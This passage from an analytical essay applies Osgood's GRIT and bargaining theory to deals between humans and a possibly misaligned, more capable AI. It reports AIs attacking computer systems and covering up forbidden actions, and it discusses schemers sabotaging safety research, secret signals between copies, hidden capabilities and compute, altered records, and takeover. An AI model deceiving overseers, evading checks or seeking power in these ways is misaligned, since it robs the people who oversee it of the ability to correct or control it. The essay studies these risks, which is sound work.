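Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings, is less optimistic. He wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

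These incidents are evidence that today's models are unreliable, but they are also some evidence against the idea that the models are patient imitators. An AI partway through a 238-period deception would have reason to avoid a clumsy cover-up that could expose it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models seemed "pretty well aligned" to him, but that he remained very worried about future ones. These views are consistent if good behavior today is weak evidence of how models would behave under much greater temptation.

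### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then privately chose what they would actually do. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and eight of these were concessions of some kind.

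In 329 turns of play, no model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the position before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of choices. When the models backed down, they used less force but gave nothing up.

Payne suggests that the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. If so, they acted on the belief that Osgood most wanted to change. But the models were playing a role, and in some scenarios they were told that backing down would cost them allies or bring down their government. A person playing a Cold War leader under those instructions might not have conceded much either. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an AI would treat humans when acting for itself, but they do suggest that AI systems in a contest will not necessarily arrive at GRIT on their own.

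Claude's announcements were reliable only when little was at stake, which is Wheeler's worry about GRIT. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of low-level moves, but went further than it had announced in 70% of mid-level moves and 60% of the most aggressive ones. Its opponents could see this record and still failed to adjust.

GPT-5.2 is the more troubling case. In games without a deadline, it was so restrained that it lost every match against the other models. This restraint seemed to carry over from an earlier tournament of simpler games, in which OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt them. But in games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 won 75% of its matches.

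In one of those games, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. On the next and final turn it chose a large nuclear campaign, which a rule simulating accidents then turned into all-out nuclear war. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional weapons.

The deadlines came with different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change. Payne also leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had been building a false reputation on purpose or had been sincerely cautious until the prospect of losing changed its calculations. Either way, 18 turns of restraint gave Gemini poor evidence about the nineteenth. Humans relying on an AI's record would face the same risk, even if the AI had never planned to deceive them.

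## What humans could give a stronger AI in return

Under Osgood's rules, humans would have to reciprocate an AI's concessions before it took larger steps. Their concessions could differ in kind and size from the AI's, but humans would still need to find something the AI values that they can safely give up.

### Six possible answers

| What humans could offer | Who could grant it | Could they take it back? | Would it add to the AI's power? |
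|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standing or property | Legislatures and courts | Yes, but slowly, and the AI may already have spent its money | Yes, as its wealth grows |
| Computing resources | Companies that own the chips | Yes, while they control the data center | Yes, directly |
| Wider permissions | The developer or a customer | Yes, for future actions | Usually |
| Truthful information about its situation | Mainly the developer | Only by erasing it from the AI's memory | Sometimes |
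| Restraint in building rival systems | All the leading developers, or their governments | Yes, but they may not recover the lost time | Yes, compared with its rivals |
| An end to resistance | Nearly everyone | Probably not | Yes, more than anything else here |

A company can give its own model more computing time. But it can't promise that its competitors will stop building rival systems, and nobody can promise that eight billion people will stop resisting. Any concessions an AI received in return would come from particular companies and governments, each of which can make commitments only for itself.

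Information looks like the safest thing to offer. A developer could truthfully tell an AI whether it plans to retrain it, or what it did with the AI's last concession. But if the AI also learned which of its conversations were tests, it would know when it could misbehave unobserved.

If humans stopped resisting, they would give up inspection, shutdown and the threat of a fight. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that humans have two kinds of leverage over an AI that does not care about them. It may need what they supply, and they may be able to harm or hinder it. Once it no longer needs what they supply, they have only the second kind.

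### Rewards that make humans less safe

More computers, more money and freedom from shutdown would help an AI reach almost any ambitious goal. A hostile AI would therefore want these rewards most, but they would also make it more dangerous.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein describes two bargains that would themselves shift power. Letting an AI improve itself a little would put it in a slightly stronger position in the next negotiation, while accepting an off-switch would put it in a weaker one. He compares such disputes to the one over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would have a decisive military advantage.

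A benign AI might also want more computers, perhaps to cure diseases faster, so humans can't identify a hostile AI by what it asks for. They have to consider how much harm a reward would do if they were wrong about the AI. Suppose they are 80% confident that it is benign, and extra computing power would raise a hostile AI's chance of taking over by 10 percentage points. Granting the computing power then adds 2 percentage points to the overall risk of a takeover. If humans will accept only 0.1 percentage points of added risk, they need to be 99% confident that the AI is benign. They could never become that confident from concessions that a hostile AI patiently imitating a benign one would also make.

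Humans could instead respond to an AI's concessions in ways that transfer little or no power. A company could publicly confirm that a concession was real and say what it had changed as a result. It could promise to keep a copy of the model instead of deleting it, ask for the model's opinion before retraining it, or let it decline tasks it objects to. It could also set money aside for the AI until people have better ways of judging whether the AI was honest. Money is a form of power, but the delay would keep the AI from using it while humans were least able to check what it was doing.

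These offers might satisfy an AI with modest wants, and they would let a benign AI see whether humans do what they say. They would not placate a hostile AI that expected to win everything by force.

### Why the two sides might fail to reach a bargain

Goldstein starts from the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of war. Because war destroys things, some peaceful division should leave both sides better off than fighting. If war would destroy 20% of all resources and the sides are evenly matched, each expects to get 40% by fighting, so both should prefer an even split without war.

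Humans and the AI may fight anyway if they disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy 20% of the resources, and humans think they have a 60% chance of winning while the AI puts its own chance at 70%. Humans then expect to get 48% of the original resources by fighting, and the AI expects 56%. These add up to 104%, so no peaceful division can give both sides as much as they expect from war. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely because people measure AI capabilities badly, there has been no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from, and each side could gain by bluffing.

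The two sides may also be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose war would destroy 20% of the resources, and humans would have a 70% chance of winning today but only a 10% chance after the AI improves. Fighting now would win them 56% of the resources on average. Once the AI improves, it could expect 72% from fighting, so it would have no selfish reason to leave humans more than 28%, whatever it had promised. Humans who foresee this may prefer to attack first, and an AI that foresees their attack may strike before they do.

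The best reply to this argument is Fearon's finding, which Goldstein himself cites, that rational rivals may still be able to avoid war by bargaining when power shifts gradually. They can adjust their agreement a little at a time, which suits Osgood's small steps. But a new AI model can be much more capable than the one before it. Goldstein therefore recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, which would also make GRIT more workable.

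He raises a separate problem for tit-for-tat. Human enemies can spare each other's cities and civilians, but an AI may have neither, so it is unclear what would count as treating it the same way. This matters less for GRIT because each side can return a concession with a different kind of concession, though they would still need to roughly agree on what counts as a fair return.

Goldstein is discussing AIs of roughly human-level power. He thinks bargaining models explain as little about an AI far stronger than humans as they do about people stepping on anthills. His argument is therefore strongest for the years before an AI becomes dominant, when humans have the most to offer and are most able to withhold it.

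### Rights as a basis for exchange

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that the law give capable AIs some of the rights that companies have. They imagine humans and a misaligned AI each deciding whether to attack. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

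A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. A right not to be switched off would also be unreliable. It makes the AI better off only by making its owner worse off, so the AI would expect humans to withdraw it when it became inconvenient. There may also be no split that both sides would accept. In one example, the AI must get at least 1,000 to accept human control, and humans must keep at least 3,000 to prefer exercising that control to leaving the AI alone. Both conditions can be met if control is worth 5,000 in total, but not if it is worth 3,999.

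Salib and Goldstein prefer giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. They suppose that each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, the total from trading is more than the 5,000 that a successful attack is worth.

They add that if the sides valued later exchanges less than earlier ones, it would simply take more exchanges for peace to beat attacking, but this isn't always true. If each exchange is worth 0.999 times the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than an attack. Trade beats an attack only if the ratio is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, this means valuing next year at least about 80% as much as this year, which is not very demanding. But if the AI's gain from each exchange fell from 3 to 1 as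 it came to need humans less, an endless series with a ratio of 0.9994 would be worth only about 1,667, and the AI would do better by attacking.

Mohseni develops this into the strongest objection to relying on trade. Suppose an AI could produce 90% as much without humans, and humans could do damage equal to 5% of what it could produce. If the AI does not care about humans, it will leave them at most 15% of all resources. If they need 20% to be as well off as they were before AI, no bargain will give them enough. The 5% would also shrink if the AI became more productive and humans could do no more damage than before. Competition between AIs for human partners would not solve this, because no AI would give humans more than their help was worth.

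Salib and Goldstein think humans could remain useful for a long time, even to an AI that was better at everything. A lawyer who does taxes faster than her accountant may still hire him because her time is worth more in court. Similarly, an AI with too few chips might pay people to maintain its servers to free its chips for more valuable work. But this works only if the AI's scarcest resource is something humans don't need. An AI short of energy might prefer to take the energy that keeps people alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not protect humans from such an AI.

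Rights would also make an AI richer, and it could spend the money on chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein suggest recognizing its rights only while it does not use its wealth to become more dangerous to humans. They also argue that conflict is practically certain without rights if an AI is strong enough to threaten humans but not strong enough to ignore them. By their reasoning, granting rights should make conflict less likely and at worst would delay it. That conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs they chose, and a later war against a richer AI could be much worse.

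Episode 44 of AXRP (2025), an interview with Salib, also discusses whether companies could profitably make AIs with rights. A company that had spent billions training a model would probably not want it to sell its work elsewhere. Legislators might therefore have to grant AIs these rights against the wishes of the companies that own them.

### Making deals while humans are stronger

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes bargaining with "schemers", misaligned AIs that secretly work against their developers while appearing to cooperate, before they are strong enough to take over. Under such a deal, an AI might reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, report security flaws, or disclose the signals its copies use to cooperate secretly. Unlike the side that makes the first concession in GRIT, the AI would know what it would receive before it gave anything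 up.

The company would pay a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests, since an AI can't currently sue anyone. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could judge, with better tools, whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI could then use the money for any harmless purpose, such as supporting a cause or running computers to think about its own values. In the meantime, the AI would have some reason to keep the deal, because it would expect payment only if humans stayed in control.

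Timing matters because the AI's alternative improves as it gets stronger. Suppose a successful takeover would be worth 100 to the AI, it values every unit equally, and it would give up its chance of a takeover by accepting a deal. The smallest offer it would accept also depends on whether it expects humans to pay:

| AI's chance of taking over | Smallest offer if it thinks payment is 40% likely | Smallest offer if it thinks payment is 80% likely |
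|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 30% | 75 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 125 | 62.5 |

At a 50% chance, an AI that doubts human promises would require more than humans could give. A more believable promise would halve the amount required, but it would still be enormous.

An AI that valued each extra unit of resources less than the last might settle for much less than everything. In an example about the United States and China, Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) supposes that each side will end up with either 10,000 units of resources or one, and that each cares about proportional gains. With even odds, a guaranteed 100 units is as good as the gamble, so both sides would accept an even split of 5,000 each. A side that becomes more than about 92% sure of winning will refuse that split. On the same assumptions, an AI that was 99% sure of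 winning would demand about 91% of everything, so humans could still make a deal with it but would get far less than if they had agreed earlier.

Early deals attract the AIs that humans least need to fear. An AI that is confident of taking over can refuse, and a deal with today's model does not bind a stronger one next year. Redwood Research replies that the early AI could help humans catch the later one. This seems reasonable if humans can check the early AI's help.

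Humans also have to know that the AI is still weak. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, both benign and hostile AIs may hide their abilities. Offering to pay AIs that confess to scheming may instead lead harmless ones to confess falsely. Redwood Research would pay only AIs that had actually been scheming and could actually help, but it may take years to identify them.

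### Would a dominant AI leave humans productive?

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson argues that even a misaligned AI far stronger than any government might have selfish reasons not to ruin humanity. If several such AIs competed, people could move from one that took too much to one that took less. If a single AI ruled everyone, it would benefit from what they produced, much as a dictator who expects to stay in power gains more by taxing his subjects every year than by robbing them once.

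Suppose the AI could seize goods worth 100 this year, after which people would produce so little that it could take only 10 in each later year. Or it could tax people, taking 40 every year and leaving them enough to keep working. Taxing is at least as profitable if the AI values goods received next year at least two-thirds as much as goods received now. Thompson expects an AI that can make backups of itself to be patient enough to choose taxation. It might promise a fixed tax rate to encourage people to produce more.

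Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. If people refused to produce more than they needed to survive, the AI would find little worth stealing and might pay them in advance to produce more. But this works only if the AI can't force them to work. Elsewhere he accepts that an AI might enslave humans, though he expects it to feed them and keep them healthy if that made them more productive.

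His argument fails if the AI can replace humans with something better. If it could seize their land and fill it with machines that produced 50 a year, it would get 100 at once and 50 a year afterwards, instead of 40 a year from taxes. No amount of patience would protect people, and a more patient AI would gain even more from replacing them. Mohseni gives the example of American horses and mules. Their owners also cared about their productivity, but most of the animals disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

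Mohseni's most pessimistic conclusions depend on the AI always wanting more resources. He agrees that an AI with limited wants might leave humans alone, and that economic growth could make humans cheap to support. Thompson has therefore found a real reason for restraint, but it is strongest while human work remains valuable. Humans would also learn little about the AI's intentions from this restraint, since a hostile AI would have the same reason to tax them instead of destroying them.

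### Would an AI believe human promises?

Once it became dominant, an AI could take whatever humans owed it by force. The credibility of human promises matters more before then, while humans can still break them without much consequence.

Companies have so far promised their models little. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes how Claude should behave. In it, the company said it would explain its reasoning to Claude, seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that affect it, and aim to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. For now, Anthropic asks Claude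 not to undermine human oversight.

Giving an AI more autonomy as trust grows is close to what Osgood proposed, but Anthropic has not said how much trust is enough, how it will measure trust, or who else will judge. It can decide that there is not yet enough trust, or rewrite the document. Its promise to keep old models is more specific, and storing a model that nobody is running gives that model no power. But storing files costs little, so a company that cared only about its reputation might make the same promise.

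Redwood Research suggests that humans build a track record now by making small deals and paying immediately when an AI can show that its behavior has improved. Spending money on a foundation and legal arrangements would also make larger promises more believable. AIs could read in their training data about these arrangements and any promises companies had broken.

Developers damage their credibility when they train models on invented facts or test them in fictional situations. An AI that receives an offer may reasonably suspect that the offer is another test. A company could promise never to fake an offer and let outsiders audit its tests, but it could then no longer rehearse these negotiations. The AI also risks more than the humans do by negotiating, because they will remember whatever it reveals and the AI by default will not.

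### Five steps under Osgood's rules

Suppose a company has an AI that outperforms its researchers at nearly everything. The company can still shut it down, but nobody is sure for how much longer. The AI announces a policy of reducing mutual suspicion, then announces each step before taking it and invites an answer:

| Step | The AI's concession | Human check | Human answer | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
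| 1 | It reports flaws in the software that confines it | Engineers test the flaws and see whether it reported others they already knew about | Public confirmation and a payment into escrow | Stop if it left out flaws it had evidently found |
| 2 | It discloses past sabotage and secret signals between its copies | Investigators compare its account with stored records | No punishment for what it disclosed, and a promise to keep its weights | Stop if the records show serious acts it left out |
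| 3 | It helps build a tool for reading its reasoning | A separate team tries the tool on models in which the team has hidden goals | Truthful information about the company's plans for it, and a right to decline some tasks | Stop if the tool misses the hidden goals |
| 4 | It gives up half its chips, which inspectors destroy | Inspectors count the rest and measure electricity use | Freedom to run low-risk experiments without asking first | Withdraw the freedom if they find hidden computing |
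| 5 | It trains its successor to accept the same limits | Researchers try to predict how a stronger system will behave | Humans give up the power to shut it down | None that humans could enforce afterwards |

Stopping here means humans offer nothing larger until the AI has explained the problem and completed another small step. Under Osgood's rules, humans would not retaliate for every disappointment, but they would have to repair any damage and withdraw whatever the AI had exploited.

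The company can accept the first three concessions even if it barely trusts the AI, because they are useful whatever the AI's motives are and the answers give the AI almost no new power.

The check in step 1 is less reliable than it looks, because a hostile AI would not choose at random which flaws to keep secret. If it were much better at security than the engineers, it could probably guess which flaws they had found, report those, and keep the ones they were least likely to discover. The check would work better against an AI that did choose at random. If that AI had found 20 flaws, including five that the engineers already knew about, and kept five of the 20 secret, there would be an 81% chance that the engineers knew about at least one of the flaws it kept secret.

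Step 2 has a similar problem, because the AI may have altered the records or acted where nobody was keeping any. Step 3 could provide the best evidence in the sequence, since a working tool would reveal something about the AI beyond what it chose to show. But the tool might work on the team's smaller models and fail on the AI that helped design it.

In step 4, humans give the AI some real freedom for the first time. This is a better concession than more chips or money because humans can withdraw it. But if the AI had hidden copies or had learned to do the same work with fewer chips, humans could easily believe they had weakened it when they had not.

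The company might want an extra rule that ends the process if the AI becomes too capable. This rule could make even a benign AI conceal its progress, because of the incentive to hide ability that Mohseni describes. The stopping rules in the table depend on what the AI did or hid, so they would give a benign AI less reason to hide that it had become more capable.

The sequence fails at step 5. Osgood would not let either superpower give up its ability to retaliate, however friendly the other had become, and humans' closest equivalent is the power to shut the AI down. Without it, they could not respond if the successor abandoned its limits. They should therefore refuse to give up that power even after four successful steps, and continue with smaller exchanges if the AI is willing.

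The process could also fail earlier without anyone noticing. The stopping rules work only while humans can enforce them, and humans might lose that ability during step 2 or 3. The company would go on checking its concessions and approving the next ones, unaware that the AI no longer had to accept a refusal.
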